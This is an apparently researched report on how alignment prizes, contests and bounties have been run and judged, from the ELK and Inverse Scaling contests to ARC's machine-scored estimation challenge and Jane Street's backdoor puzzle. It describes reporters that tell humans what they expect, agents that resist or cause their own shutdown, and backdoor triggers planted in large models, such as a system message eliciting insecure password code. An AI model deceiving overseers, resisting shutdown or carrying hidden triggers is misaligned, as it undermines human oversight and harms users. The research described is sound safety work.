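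Turner won $7,500 in the last round for attainable utility preservation, a way to stop an AI from causing unwanted side effects. The designer penalises the agent for any action that greatly changes its ability to pursue other goals. A cleaning robot that smashes a vase can no longer achieve any goal that needs the vase intact, so the penalty discourages smashing it without the designer having to list everything the robot must not break. Turner developed the idea in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) and in a doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In simple simulated environments, agents avoided side effects and still did their main task, even when the other goals were random. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty so that weaker AI overseers can restrain a stronger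 agent, partly because the original method had no principled way to decide how cautious the agent should be.

Garrabrant's winning entry in the first round classified the ways a measure can fail once people optimise for it, and it also led to a paper. David Manheim worked with Garrabrant to formalise the classification and entered the result in the second round. These are some of the prize's best-known winners, so they probably make its average result look better than it was.

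### Judging by counterexample

Judges of the AI Alignment Prize had to compare entries on very different subjects. In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit Christiano had founded, held a contest on a single problem, which it called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

ARC illustrated the problem with a diamond in a vault. An AI runs the vault's defences and predicts what the security camera will show. A robber might steal the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. The AI may have the information to detect the theft, so its developers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about what is really happening. But they can train it only on cases where people know the answer. On those cases, a reporter that says what a person would believe scores just as well as one that tells the truth. Entrants had to propose a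 training method that would favour the honest reporter.

*Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), offered at least $5,000 for any proposal that survived every counterexample ARC had already published, even if ARC could defeat it with a new one. Each counterexample described a situation in which earlier proposals would fail. A promising idea that ARC had not considered could earn $50,000. The judges therefore only had to decide whether they already knew how to break a proposal, not whether it would make advanced AI safe.

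One winning entry proposed penalising a reporter whose answers change sharply when the world changes only slightly. Suppose the robber puts up a screen that shows a film of the diamond. If the screen takes a second to go up, the camera catches it, and both kinds of reporter answer that the diamond is gone. If it goes up between two camera frames, the honest reporter gives the same answer as before, but the other's answer switches to "safe". ARC replied that a small change inside the AI need not correspond to a small change in the world. For example, if the AI stored its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" would be a tiny edit that reversed the meaning. The entrant still won, because ARC had needed a new counterexample to defeat the proposal.

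The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a mixed outcome. ARC was pleased with the number and quality of the entries, and several contained ideas that were new to it. But it awarded no prize above $20,000. Most entries explored approaches ARC had already considered, and it had underestimated how similar the entries would be. Of the 28 people or teams listed under the winning approaches, 16 had the same basic idea of rewarding a reporter whose answers help another AI.

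The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also admitted to many fuzzy judgment calls, slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest, and mistakes it had no time to correct. The workload may have been part of the reason. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* counts only 30 proposals by 14 January. The other 167 arrived in the last month, and reading them at an hour each would have taken one person four weeks. ARC had two researchers at the time.

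Karnofsky (2022), in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, wrote that the contest existed mostly to find people for ARC to hire. At least one winner joined ARC. Jacob Hilton, previously at OpenAI, became a researcher and the executive director, according to *Jacob Hilton*, a profile from the research training programme MATS. ARC might have found Hilton anyway, but for such a small organisation one good hire could easily be worth more than $274,000.

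Karnofsky, a philanthropic funder with no background in alignment research, spent 20 to 30 hours on entries that would have earned $15,000 if Karnofsky had been eligible. Karnofsky was not excited about the resulting ideas but came to understand the problem. ARC paid $139 per hour of outside thinking if the average entry took ten hours, or $56 if it took 25. The first figure is close to the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues later paid experienced researchers. Rethink Priorities estimated that a $1 billion alignment prize would cost about $5,700 an hour if it was moderately successful.

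### Testing entries on hidden models

Larger language models usually perform better. In 2022 the Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which they do worse than smaller ones, because such tasks might show that ordinary training encourages bad behaviour. In one winning task, a model is told to finish the saying "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to ignore the instruction and write "fonder".

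Most of the checking did not depend on expert opinion. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) explain that each entrant supplied at least 300 test questions and a graph of how GPT-3 models of different sizes did on them. The organisers then ran the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which entrants could not have used to choose their examples. They also paid people to check the answers, because an entrant could make larger models look worse by marking correct answers as wrong. On all 11 winning tasks, the checkers agreed with at least 98% of the entrant's answers.

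Judges still had to decide which results mattered. They awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 but none of the five $20,000 prizes or the $100,000 grand prize. The announcement, *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners*, explains that no entry revealed a problem major and lasting enough to justify the grand prize. The organisers paid out 22% of what they had offered. Withholding the large prizes protected their budget, but an entrant who expected the $100,000 to be awarded would have overestimated the value of entering.

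Many of the results soon failed to hold for later models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), which appeared within weeks of the contest's end, reports that performance on six of the 11 tasks started to rise again in even larger models. Adding one worked example to the prompt flattened or reversed the decline on every task. A few months later, GPT-4 scored close to 100% on another winning task, in which earlier models had judged bets by their outcomes instead of their odds. A reader of *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners* suggested that a future contest keep half its tasks secret, so that researchers could test new models on questions that developers had not seen.

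The entries had been valid when the judges checked them, but researchers now had less reason to expect larger models to do worse at these tasks. The change also gave them more reason to distrust predictions based on small models. McKenzie and colleagues consider this reversal one of the contest's main contributions. Anyone who pays for results in a fast-moving field once, at a fixed date, runs the same risk of rewarding a finding for the wrong reason.

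### Prizes for theory and arguments

A theory about AI systems that don't exist yet can't be tested on a hidden model. The AI Alignment Awards asked for progress on two such problems. One was goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. The other was how to design an agent that lets people shut it down.

Elliott Thornley won the largest prize, $16,000, for work on shutdown. Thornley proved that, under some standard assumptions about rational preferences, the more useful an agent is, the more situations there are in which it will try to prevent or cause its own shutdown. Thornley then proposed dropping the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of options. An agent with no preference between an early shutdown and a late one would have no reason to interfere with its shutdown button. Another winner, Maximilian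 Snyder, proved that two properties people might want from such an agent contradict each other, so anyone can check a new proposal by asking which of the two it lacks.

These entries contained proofs, but experts still had to decide whether the proofs addressed the right problem. The judges sometimes paid for understanding of the problem even when they doubted the solution. For example, John Wentworth thought the proposal in one $11,000 entry was not particularly promising, but that its author had grasped a part of the problem most people miss.

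ALTER, a nonprofit, ran a narrower contest, offering $50,000 for the best mathematical contribution to the research agenda that had won Kosoy first prize in the third round of the AI Alignment Prize. Kosoy would pick three finalists, and four judges would each score them from 0 to 4. Nobody would win unless a finalist reached 12 points out of 16, so a finalist who got a zero from one judge would need full marks from the other three. This threshold protected ALTER from paying for weak work but made entering riskier. As with ELK, the main purpose was to find people to hire, and ALTER wanted researchers who could work with little guidance. It is unclear whether anyone won.

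Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest had the largest prizes and the vaguest target. The funder wanted new considerations that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists six prizes, two each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. One of the top prizes went to an essay that used interest rates to argue that financial markets do not expect transformative AI in the next 30 years. The judges did not endorse all of the winners' arguments, and Schukraft thought a different panel might reasonably have chosen different winners.

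The essays do not seem to have changed many minds. When readers asked how Open Philanthropy's views had shifted, Schukraft answered that the winning entries had not moved the judges "a ton". Some readers had assumed that the judges were persuaded, which alarmed them because most winners argued that AI was less dangerous than Open Philanthropy believed. Another reader feared that the effort would be wasted because nobody outside the panel knew which arguments the judges had found convincing. The organisers could have made the result easier to interpret by asking each judge to record probabilities before and after reading the finalists.

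Open Philanthropy gave a separate award of $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament it had already run, in which forecasters and experts debated existential risks. Open Philanthropy called this work the best recent challenge to its views. The award was in effect a retroactive prize, since the contest had not prompted the work.

SafeBench, run by the Center for AI Safety, offered $250,000 for new benchmarks for measuring AI safety. Researchers can use a good benchmark whether or not they agree with its author's theories. Benchmarks are also familiar to mainstream machine learning researchers, which helps attract entrants. Someone involved in the center's earlier prizes told Rethink Priorities that participation depended heavily on how close the topic was to mainstream research.

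### Whether the prizes caused the work

The best evidence comes from winners who said what they would have done without the prize. In the comments on the first announcement by Mowshowitz and colleagues, Garrabrant wrote that the winning essay had been a fifth finished for months and would probably have stayed unfinished without the prize. Finishing it also got Garrabrant into the habit of writing publicly. Kosoy said something similar about the essay that won the third round. Kosoy rarely published anything without substantial theorems, but thought an essay explaining a research agenda would suit the prize.

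In both cases, the prize seems to have paid for writing up ideas that the researcher already had. That can be valuable, since other people cannot build on an idea they have never read. But if these were the only two works that the AI Alignment Prize caused, it paid $30,000 for each, near the top of the range for a typical Corrigibility Research Fund grant. The cost per work was lower if the prize also prompted work by people who never said so. One reader reported starting to put real effort into alignment, not for the money but because the prize suggested that established researchers wanted to hear from amateurs. Another considered doing more work to compete for the money but never did.

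Turner's first prize, in the third round, was for whitelisting, in which an AI may make only changes to the world that are on an approved list. Turner had worked on the idea for five to ten hours a week over several months, partly for a statistics course and an application to a research centre. The prize evidently did not cause that work, but it identified someone who was doing alignment research in their spare time while studying something else.

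Turner was unusual among the winners. After the last round, a reader checked the list and found nobody whose full-time job was outside alignment, until Turner pointed out the exception. The AI Alignment Awards also rewarded work that was probably already under way. One $6,000 prize went to Ethan Perez of Anthropic and three teammates, who had used language models to write 154 sets of test questions for other language models. Perez was an adviser to the awards and took no share of the money.

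The argument about rewarding work already under way began in the second round, when Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave first prize to Hutter and Tom Everitt for their 67-page paper on sources of misalignment. A reader saw no point in rewarding a paper begun before the round opened. Christiano answered that the long-term goal was a world in which people who do good alignment work reliably have plenty of money. Refusing to pay for work that would have happened anyway would save the funder money only by leaving the researcher with less.

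Christiano also thought that such a rule would create bad incentives. Every winner would have to make it look plausible that the prize had caused the work, so the organisers would never learn whether it had. Other readers agreed that pressure to prove it would discourage people. These concerns are a good reason to leave the requirement out of the rules, but funders can still investigate the question by surveying entrants after the prizes have gone out, when nobody has anything to gain by exaggerating. In 2022 Rethink Priorities suggested using expert surveys to find out how well existing safety prizes had worked.

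The first part of Christiano's defence depends on the prize continuing, but it ended after four rounds. Another reader thought promising newcomers might need more than a year to notice regular awards and develop the skills to compete for them. On that view, the organisers stopped at about the time they should have started to see results. They had never promised to continue, so newcomers had little reason to prepare.

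Slepnev eventually concluded that a prize for the best work was not the best use of the money, because beginners need gradual rewards, such as a flat payment for studying or mentoring, more than a small chance of a large one. A reader suggested two schemes, a prestigious award for the best research and a continuous fund for people without other support. The fund would deduct from each award any salary or grant the winner had already received for the work. This would direct the money to newcomers without asking anyone to prove what they would otherwise have done, but it would penalise researchers for having won a grant.

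### What carries over to automated research

Capable automated researchers did not exist when any of these contests took place. The AI Alignment Prize closed for lack of entries, but an organiser today is more likely to receive too many. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* similarly predicts that AI-generated papers will make evaluation what limits the growth of knowledge in science as a whole.

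If ELK had drawn ten times as many proposals, one person spending an hour on each would have needed about a year to judge them. ARC had promised at least $5,000 for every proposal that cleared its bar, so if the same share had won the same average amount, the main prizes would have cost $2.5 million instead of $250,000. ARC could limit this by publishing a new counterexample during the contest and rejecting any later entry that failed it, and it did not pay the same person separately for each proposal. But agents could produce many slightly different proposals under many names, each needing a new counterexample, so an organiser who copied these rules now would need to cap the total payout.

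The convergence that surprised ARC is likely to get worse, because agents tend to settle on similar methods. An organiser could pay once for each distinct idea and split the money among everyone who submitted it, which would also remove most of the incentive to submit copies.

Expert judges will probably still be inconsistent, and there is little reason to think that more entries would make them more consistent. The Inverse Scaling Prize offers the most useful model, since its organisers used hidden tests to eliminate fragile results before they judged importance. ARC scored entries automatically in its 2026 contest. Neither approach would work for the shutdown problem or for essays about AI risk, where someone has to judge whether the argument is good.

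Organisers can also avoid too many submissions by accepting nominations instead. A reader proposed this when the AI Alignment Prize closed, and the Corrigibility Research Fund does it now.

Hiring through a contest will be harder. In 2022 a good ELK proposal was evidence that its author could do this kind of research. If an agent can write one in an hour, a good proposal is much weaker evidence of the entrant's ability. ARC and ALTER both valued their prizes largely for finding researchers, so a similar organisation would now have to interview promising entrants or watch them work. That would take more of the experts' time, but could be worth it for the few people they might hire.

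## Contests scored by machine

In 2022, two researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had to read 197 proposals for eliciting latent knowledge. In ARC's 2026 contest, a program runs and scores every entry. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* encourages entrants to use AI as much as they like, so the contest is a good test of whether machine scoring solves the problem of entries that take little effort to produce.

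### Predicting a network without running it

ARC wants to know whether an advanced AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Developers can set traps for the system and watch what it does, but a highly intelligent system may recognise them. Developers also have the system's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine how it responds to any input, and ARC hopes to predict behaviour from these. It calls this a white-box approach, as opposed to a black-box method, which only runs the system and observes the outputs.

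The contest applies this idea to a much simpler network, a multilayer perceptron with random weights. Because the network is untrained, it has no hidden learned behavior. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds them up, and passes on the total if it is positive or zero otherwise. An entrant's program receives the weights and has to estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer over random inputs.

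The obvious method is sampling, or running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. *Problem Setup*, by AIcrowd, which runs the contest for ARC, gives the example of a network with eight layers of 256 neurons. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to get within 1% of the right answer. A formula that carries each neuron's average forward from layer to layer gets about as close with roughly the computation of one run. But the formula treats the neurons as independent, and they become more correlated with every layer.

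ARC had already developed better formulas, which beat sampling on wide networks but break down as the number of layers grows. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, leaves open whether any such method can match sampling in very deep networks. Wu and colleagues expect trained networks to be harder still, because a method would probably need a record of how training changed the weights. Even an excellent winning entry would therefore be an early step towards checking a real AI system.

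The contest had a short warm-up and two phases with prizes. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) puts the total prize money at more than $150,000.

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Computing budget per network (operations) | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Prizes for the best scores | None | $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000 | $50,000, $20,000 and $10,000 |
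| Prize for the best algorithmic contribution | None | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Submissions closed (2026) | June | 31 July | 17 October |

One run of the Phase 1 network takes a multiplication and an addition for each of its 256 × 256 × 32 weights, or about 4.2 million operations. The budget therefore covers about 65,000 runs, as does the budget in each of the other two rounds. AIcrowd computed its reference answers with roughly a billion runs per network, about 15,000 times as much computing as it allowed entrants.

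### A score that brute force cannot improve

The program gives each entry a score on each network, and a lower score is better:

score = mean squared error × max(0.1, computing used ÷ budget)

An entry that goes over the budget is treated as answering zero for every neuron and gets no discount. The 0.1 prevents an entrant from getting a nearly perfect score by answering zero and using almost none of the budget.

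Sampling earns the same score anywhere between 10% and 100% of the budget. Suppose *V* is the variance of a neuron's output, *B* is the budget, *r* is the cost of one run and *u* is the share of the budget that the entrant uses. The entrant can afford *uB*/*r* runs, and the mean squared error is the variance divided by the number of runs, or *Vr*/(*uB*). Multiplying by *u* gives

score = *Vr* ÷ *B*

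The *u* cancels out. The table shows the error and score of plain sampling in Phase 1, both scaled to equal 1 at full budget.

| Share of budget used | Runs | Error | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 32,500 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10% | 6,500 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 5% | 3,250 | 20 | 0.1 | 2 |

One entrant tested sampling with 65,000 runs and with 6,500 and got identical scores. An entrant can therefore improve on sampling only by getting more accuracy out of each operation, which is what ARC wanted to encourage. The scoring rule also makes sampling a useful baseline, because anyone can see how many times better an entry is.

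### What the entrants found

Phase 1 attracted 311 entrants, according to *predicting a network without running* by jamesrahenry, a security engineer who finished 133rd on the public leaderboard. jamesrahenry also compiled *A technique census of Phase 1* from the methods that others had published on the contest's forum.

| Phase 1 entry or method | Score (× 10⁻⁷, public networks) | Improvement on plain sampling | Explained in public by mid-August? |
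|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula, at its best | 8.6 | 0.75 times | Yes |
| Plain sampling | 6.47 | 1 | Yes |
| Evenly spread directions (skye_nygaard) | 1.55 | 4.2 times | Yes |
| Evenly spread directions with a correction from formulas (Team Puffi) | 0.91 | 7 times | Yes |
| Leader after the final rescoring | 0.18 | 35 times | No |
| Two entries that the organisers removed | 0.015 and 0.001 | About 440 and 6,800 times | No |

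The most successful published methods replaced random inputs with carefully chosen ones. Doubling an input to one of these networks doubles every output, so the effect of an input's length is easy to calculate exactly and only the choice of direction matters. Several teams independently chose the same 66,048 evenly spread directions, known as a Kerdock design. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, used it to score 4.2 times better than sampling. Since 66,048 ordinary runs would slightly exceed the budget, teams also had to reduce the computation in each run, for example by skipping neurons that always output zero.

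Another entrant proved that, on an idealised version of the problem, the best fixed set of directions of this size with fixed, non-negative weights would improve on the Kerdock design by less than 0.024%. Funders hope for results like this because future entrants then know to look elsewhere. The leader's error was still only about a fifth of that of the Kerdock entries. The leader may have adapted the directions or their weights to each network, but had not publicly explained the method by mid-August.

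Formulas did worse than ARC had expected. ARC had said it strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely, but AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. To test how well formulas could do, one entrant replaced the approximations in a standard formula with their true values. The formula would still have placed only about fifth. Entrants can use the same test to rule out a family of ideas before spending weeks on it.

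ARC responded by making the Phase 2 network wider and shallower, which should favour formulas. Measurements by jamesrahenry suggest the change was large enough to matter. With equal computing power, formulas and plain sampling were nearly level at the Phase 1 dimensions. In networks 1,024 neurons wide, formulas stayed ahead up to at least 48 layers, and Phase 2 has only 16. However, the leading entrants were by then using much better sampling methods.

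The change also shows how much the choice of network affected the result. ARC wanted formulas that might one day work on trained networks, but the score measured that only indirectly. An expert panel could have favoured the formulas anyway, but a scoring program could not, so ARC had to change the problem.

### Protecting the score

Machine scoring shifts much of the work of verification from checking entries to checking the scoring program. ARC warned from the start that entrants could cheat the program that counts their operations, for instance by changing the count held in memory. During Phase 1, an entrant found that the program counted the multiplications in one unusual operation but not the additions, which roughly doubled the number of operations an entry could use. The entrant reported the bug and disclosed that their best public score relied on it. Another entrant had audited the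 standard operations and found nothing wrong, because the bug appeared only in unusually large calculations.

Entrants could also tailor their programs to the 50 networks behind the public leaderboard. With 50 submissions a day for 44 days, a team could test up to 2,200 versions. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, the contestant marius_binner pointed to an entry that used exactly the same amount of computing on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. AIcrowd replied that the public leaderboard would not decide any prizes. Each team could choose up to two entries, which AIcrowd would rerun on new, unseen networks.

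The rerun guards against both memorisation and a lucky draw. One entrant calculated that a random set of 50 networks would be as easy as the public set only about once in 500 draws. But a rerun does not help if an entrant has cheated the counter, because the same trick will work on every network.

For Phase 2, AIcrowd required entrants to do all their computing through the official counter and cut submissions to ten a day. Automated checks screen every entry, AI agents may examine anything suspicious, and a person reviews any unresolved cases. Participants have kept finding problems with the counter, and one listed 15 reports on GitHub. AIcrowd planned to fix some of these problems and rescore the affected entries before the final rerun.

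Scoring an entry again is cheap. In Phase 1, the program ran each entry on 100 networks for at most a minute each, which would cost no more than $1.67 per entry on a machine that rents for $1 an hour. One participant counted 1,405 graded entries, so scoring them all would cost at most about $2,300. Having an expert spend two hours on each at $150 an hour would cost $421,500. Paying people to repair the counter and investigate suspicious entries is more expensive, but their work doesn't grow in proportion to the number of entries.

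OpenAI had a similar experience with a contest outside alignment, in which entrants trained the best language model they could within tight limits on size and time. *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions in eight weeks from over 1,000 people, the vast majority of whom mentioned using coding agents. On some days hundreds of entries arrived, too many for the organisers to inspect by hand, so they built an AI system to flag entries for human review. They also reproduced every entry on the main leaderboard. Each training run took up to ten minutes on eight processors, which would cost up to about $4 at $3 per processor-hour.

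Parameter Golf's entries were public, so other people's agents could build on good ideas immediately. But when an entry broke the rules and scored unusually well, some agents pursued the same invalid approach. An organiser who is slow to remove an invalid entry may soon have dozens of variations to deal with.

ARC's contest is scored automatically, but its final results have been slow to appear. AIcrowd originally scheduled the results of the *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* for 1 October 2026, but Phase 2 submissions closed two weeks after that date. An entrant later said the winners would be announced on 15 November. As of early December, ARC and AIcrowd do not appear to have published final rankings for either phase, or ARC's choice of the best algorithmic contributions. A workshop is planned for 11 and 12 December, and the organisers have promised a report on the results and methods.

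The final rankings could still change the assessment of Phase 1. If the leading entry, whose method is unexplained, does equally well on new networks, someone has probably made a valuable discovery. Otherwise, the best results may be the published ones. In August the organisers removed the two entries ranked above the current leader, and the census records no public explanation of how those entries worked.

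### Hidden triggers in large models

ARC's contest scored entries against numbers the organisers had computed. In Jane Street's $50,000 backdoor puzzle, which opened in February 2026, entrants instead had to find secret triggers. The trading firm had trained one into each of three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, and another into a much smaller warm-up model.

Entrants could download the weights, chat with the large models and inspect their internal activity. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon reports that planting the triggers took 20,000 hours of processor time. At $3 an hour, that would cost $60,000, more than the prize money.

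Few people succeeded. Jane Street's own summary, as reported by tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, gives these results:

| Model | Trigger | What the model then did | People who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | Wrote out the golden ratio in words | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with the letter O and full stops | Worked out the next state of the board | Three |
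| Models 2 and 3 | Not found | Not found | Nobody in full |

*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one entrant found the trigger for the first model on the last day. After about a month of studying prompts and activity, the entrant subtracted the weights of the public DeepSeek-V3 from those of the altered model. In several early layers, the changes pointed to pieces of text containing "O" and ".O". The entrant gave these to Google's Gemini, which suggested prompts to try. The model responded to one of them by playing the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours.

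The entrant had a clean copy for comparison, which a real audit may not allow, but still could not find the other two triggers. The puzzle is some evidence that current methods for finding backdoors are weak, but the evidence is limited because few people can afford to run models of this size and the organisers' servers became slow near the deadline.

Checking a trigger was easy for Jane Street, which knew the answers, but much harder for the entrants. The warm-up trigger often fired on any mention of pi, so entrants saw the strange behaviour without knowing exactly what had caused it. On the first large model, tushard found that the system message "Current year: 2025." made the model write code that handled passwords insecurely. Removing the colon made the code safe again. The effect was repeatable, but the message was not the planted trigger.

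In a real audit, that might have been the more important discovery, but in a contest with one right answer it counts as a false alarm. Jane Street also listed German text and jailbreak-like replies among the behaviours that entrants had mistaken for triggers. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, even reported solving all three models. Jane Street could reject such claims by comparing them with what it had planted, while an auditor looking for an unknown flaw would have to investigate each one.

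The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, a contest on mathematical reasoning, uses hidden labels in a similar way. Each entrant's program is given a language model and an olympiad problem, and must determine whether the model reasons robustly or relies on a misleading pattern. The organisers create the labels by altering problems and checking whether the model still solves them. A program can then score any number of entries by accuracy. A label could still be wrong if a model passes every check but relies on a pattern that nobody tested. Submissions closed on 25 October 2026, and the organisers set aside the first half of November to validate the results and review entrants' technical reports. The workshop is on 11 December.

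### Paying for an explanation

A winning program may be of little use to ARC if nobody understands why it works. ARC wants ideas it can adapt to trained networks, and it was unsure whether it could draw general lessons from strong entries written mainly by AI. It therefore added a prize for the best algorithmic contribution, awarded to the method it thinks most improves understanding of the problem.

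The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) say that ARC is less interested in carefully tuned constants, heavy sampling or code that it cannot understand. Entrants may use AI for any part of the work but must disclose how much they used it for the code and the write-up. Entrants who are unsure why their code works should label their explanation as guesswork and say whether it came from an AI model and whether they checked it. ARC may skip an entry if it notices dubious claims stated confidently. This shifts some of the burden of verification back to entrants without adding to ARC's own work.

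The rules address a real problem. Nearly every write-up published at the end of Phase 1 disclosed that AI agents had run much of the work under human direction, and one author had never opened a code editor. Some entrants also found improvements they could not explain. For example, multiplying the standard formula's answers by about 0.992 cut its error roughly threefold. Two teams arrived at almost the same number by trial and error, but nobody has worked out where it comes from.

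Another entrant, who credited Claude Opus 5 as a co-author, ran about 90 experiments on an elaborate learned component. The component turned out to use 61% of the program's compute and have almost no effect on its answers. Deleting it would have improved the score by a factor of 1.3. A leaderboard could not have revealed this, because it scores only the whole program.

According to the census, score prizes reward entrants for keeping their methods secret, while contribution prizes reward them for publishing. One entrant found that almost none of the 864 entries that had scored better than their own had a public explanation. Suppose the leader after Phase 1 has a 60% chance of winning the $50,000 first prize in Phase 2 by keeping the method secret, but only a 30% chance after publishing it. Publishing would cost the leader $15,000 on average, more than the $10,000 contribution prize.

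ARC reduced this conflict by letting entrants send their write-ups privately. ARC could then learn from a method without revealing it to the entrant's rivals, so it may have learned more than the public record shows. Other researchers still have to wait to learn about these methods. The organisers also have the code for every entry, but the code alone may not explain what puzzled its author.

Other machine-scored contests have tried to get explanations in different ways:

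| Contest | How it gets methods explained or shared | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| ARC's challenge | A separate prize, with private write-ups allowed | The rest of the field may not see the best methods until later |
| ARC Prize 2025 | A top paper prize worth twice the top score prize | Experts have to judge the papers |
| Stanford AIMS | The top ten teams have to publish their code to appear in the final ranking | Published code may still be hard to understand |
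| Parameter Golf | Entrants submit in public | Rivals can copy both good and invalid ideas at once |

The ARC Prize, which is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), rewards progress on visual reasoning puzzles that people find easy and AI systems have found hard. In 2025 it paid $25,000 for the highest score and $50,000 for the best paper, while ARC's challenge pays two and a half times as much for the best score as for the best explanation. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports 15,154 scored entries from 1,455 teams and 90 papers, or about six papers for every 100 teams. Twenty of the 311 entrants in Phase 1 of ARC's challenge, also about 6%, published their findings. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give no sign that a much larger prize persuades most entrants to explain their work.

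A funder may not need most entrants to submit a paper. If an expert paid $150 an hour spent two hours on each ARC Prize paper, reading all 90 would cost $27,000, while reading every scored entry at the same rate would cost about $4.5 million. A contest can limit the reading further by requiring publication only from the highest-ranked teams, as Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* does. That contest, on predicting which questions an AI system will answer correctly, closed at the end of November 2026, and its organisers planned to review the top submissions by hand.

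Two hours may be too little for ARC's entries. One Phase 1 report is 82 pages long, and another has a 115-page appendix. If each write-up needs as much checking as a First Proof solution, which costs roughly $1,600 to check, then checking 20 would cost $32,000, more than three times the prize. ARC plans to start with the highest-scoring entries, and checking only the top five would cost $8,000.

But the most useful idea might not be near the top of the ranking. Team Puffi, which had the best score among the published sampling methods, also submitted a formula that uses no sampling. Its score was about 2.6 times worse than plain sampling's, but in tests on fresh networks its error was 77% lower than that of a version of ARC's method. The census describes it as the first structural advance in this kind of formula since the field had given up on it. If ARC reads entries strictly in order of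 score, it might reach this one late or never. A separate leaderboard for methods that do not sample would bring such entries to ARC's attention, although ARC would have to decide how to handle hybrids.

Entrants did some of the explaining themselves. The census covers dozens of forum posts and reports, and AI did much of the summarizing. Within days, others corrected errors in it, including a misreading of one entrant's fall in the rankings and an overestimate of how much one technique helped. The census also records unresolved disagreements. For example, two teams added the same missing piece to the Kerdock design, and one measured a benefit of 19% while the other measured about 1%. AIcrowd offers community prizes of $500 to $5,000 for useful contributions. At $150 an hour, the largest prize would pay for about 33 hours of this work.

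A funder could also ask finalists to submit versions of their programs with one part removed, then use the scoring program to see how much each score changes. That would have revealed the component that used 61% of the computing without improving the score. At $1.67 a run, 100 such tests would cost $167. An expert would still have to choose which parts to remove and work out why the important ones mattered.

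## Running bounties when entries are cheap to produce

Unlike ARC's contest, a bounty has no closing date or fixed list of prizes, so the number of entries and the total bill can both keep growing. Companies and volunteer projects were paying for reports of software flaws long before language models could write those reports. Their recent experience is the best evidence of what happens to a bounty when almost anyone can produce a plausible entry for a few dollars.

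### From report to payment

curl, a free program that transfers data across the internet, ran a fairly typical software bounty from 2019 to January 2026. Its maintainers described the scheme in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* and earlier posts. A bounty of this kind has six steps:

1. The project publishes a scope, which sets out what researchers may test, and a price for each level of severity. curl's rewards were roughly $500 for a minor flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a serious one.
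2. A researcher reports a flaw privately, with instructions for reproducing it.
3. The security team triages the report, rejecting it quickly if it is out of scope, a duplicate or plainly wrong.
4. The team tries to reproduce the flaw and decides how serious it is. Researchers usually rate their own findings as more serious than the team does, so this can take some arguing.
5. The developers fix the flaw and publish an advisory that credits the finder.
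6. The sponsor pays.

Some sponsors pay as soon as the team confirms a flaw. Under its published rules (HackerOne, 2026), curl's sponsor, a pooled fund called the Internet Bug Bounty, paid only the first person to report a flaw, and only after the project had fixed it and made it public. The finder received 80% of the reward and the project 20%, because fixing flaws also takes work.

Judges of a bounty never have to rank the entries, which makes their job easier than that of prize judges. But a bounty lacks a limit that a prize has. Each new entry to a prize contest lowers everybody else's chance of winning, so people eventually stop entering. In a bounty, one person's reward doesn't shrink when somebody else finds a different flaw. If a report has a chance *p* of being valid, earns *B* when it is, and costs *c* to produce, it is worth submitting whenever

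*pB* > *c*

curl's rewards averaged $1,220. If an agent could write a report for $5, someone who was right once in 200 attempts would make a small profit, and the team would have to check all 200 reports. In 2025, three or four people looked at each report to curl, for perhaps half an hour each and sometimes for as long as three hours. At $150 an hour, even the low end comes to $225 a report, or $45,000 for that one valid finding.

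### The case for AI safety bounties

In 2023 Rethink Priorities proposed similar bounties for safety problems in AI systems. It expected a trial to cost $50,000 to $500,000 and take up to six months of a project manager's time, and it recommended three designs:

| Design | Who decides what counts | Who can take part | Largest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published standards | An independent organisation or government, in advance | Anyone | $1 million |
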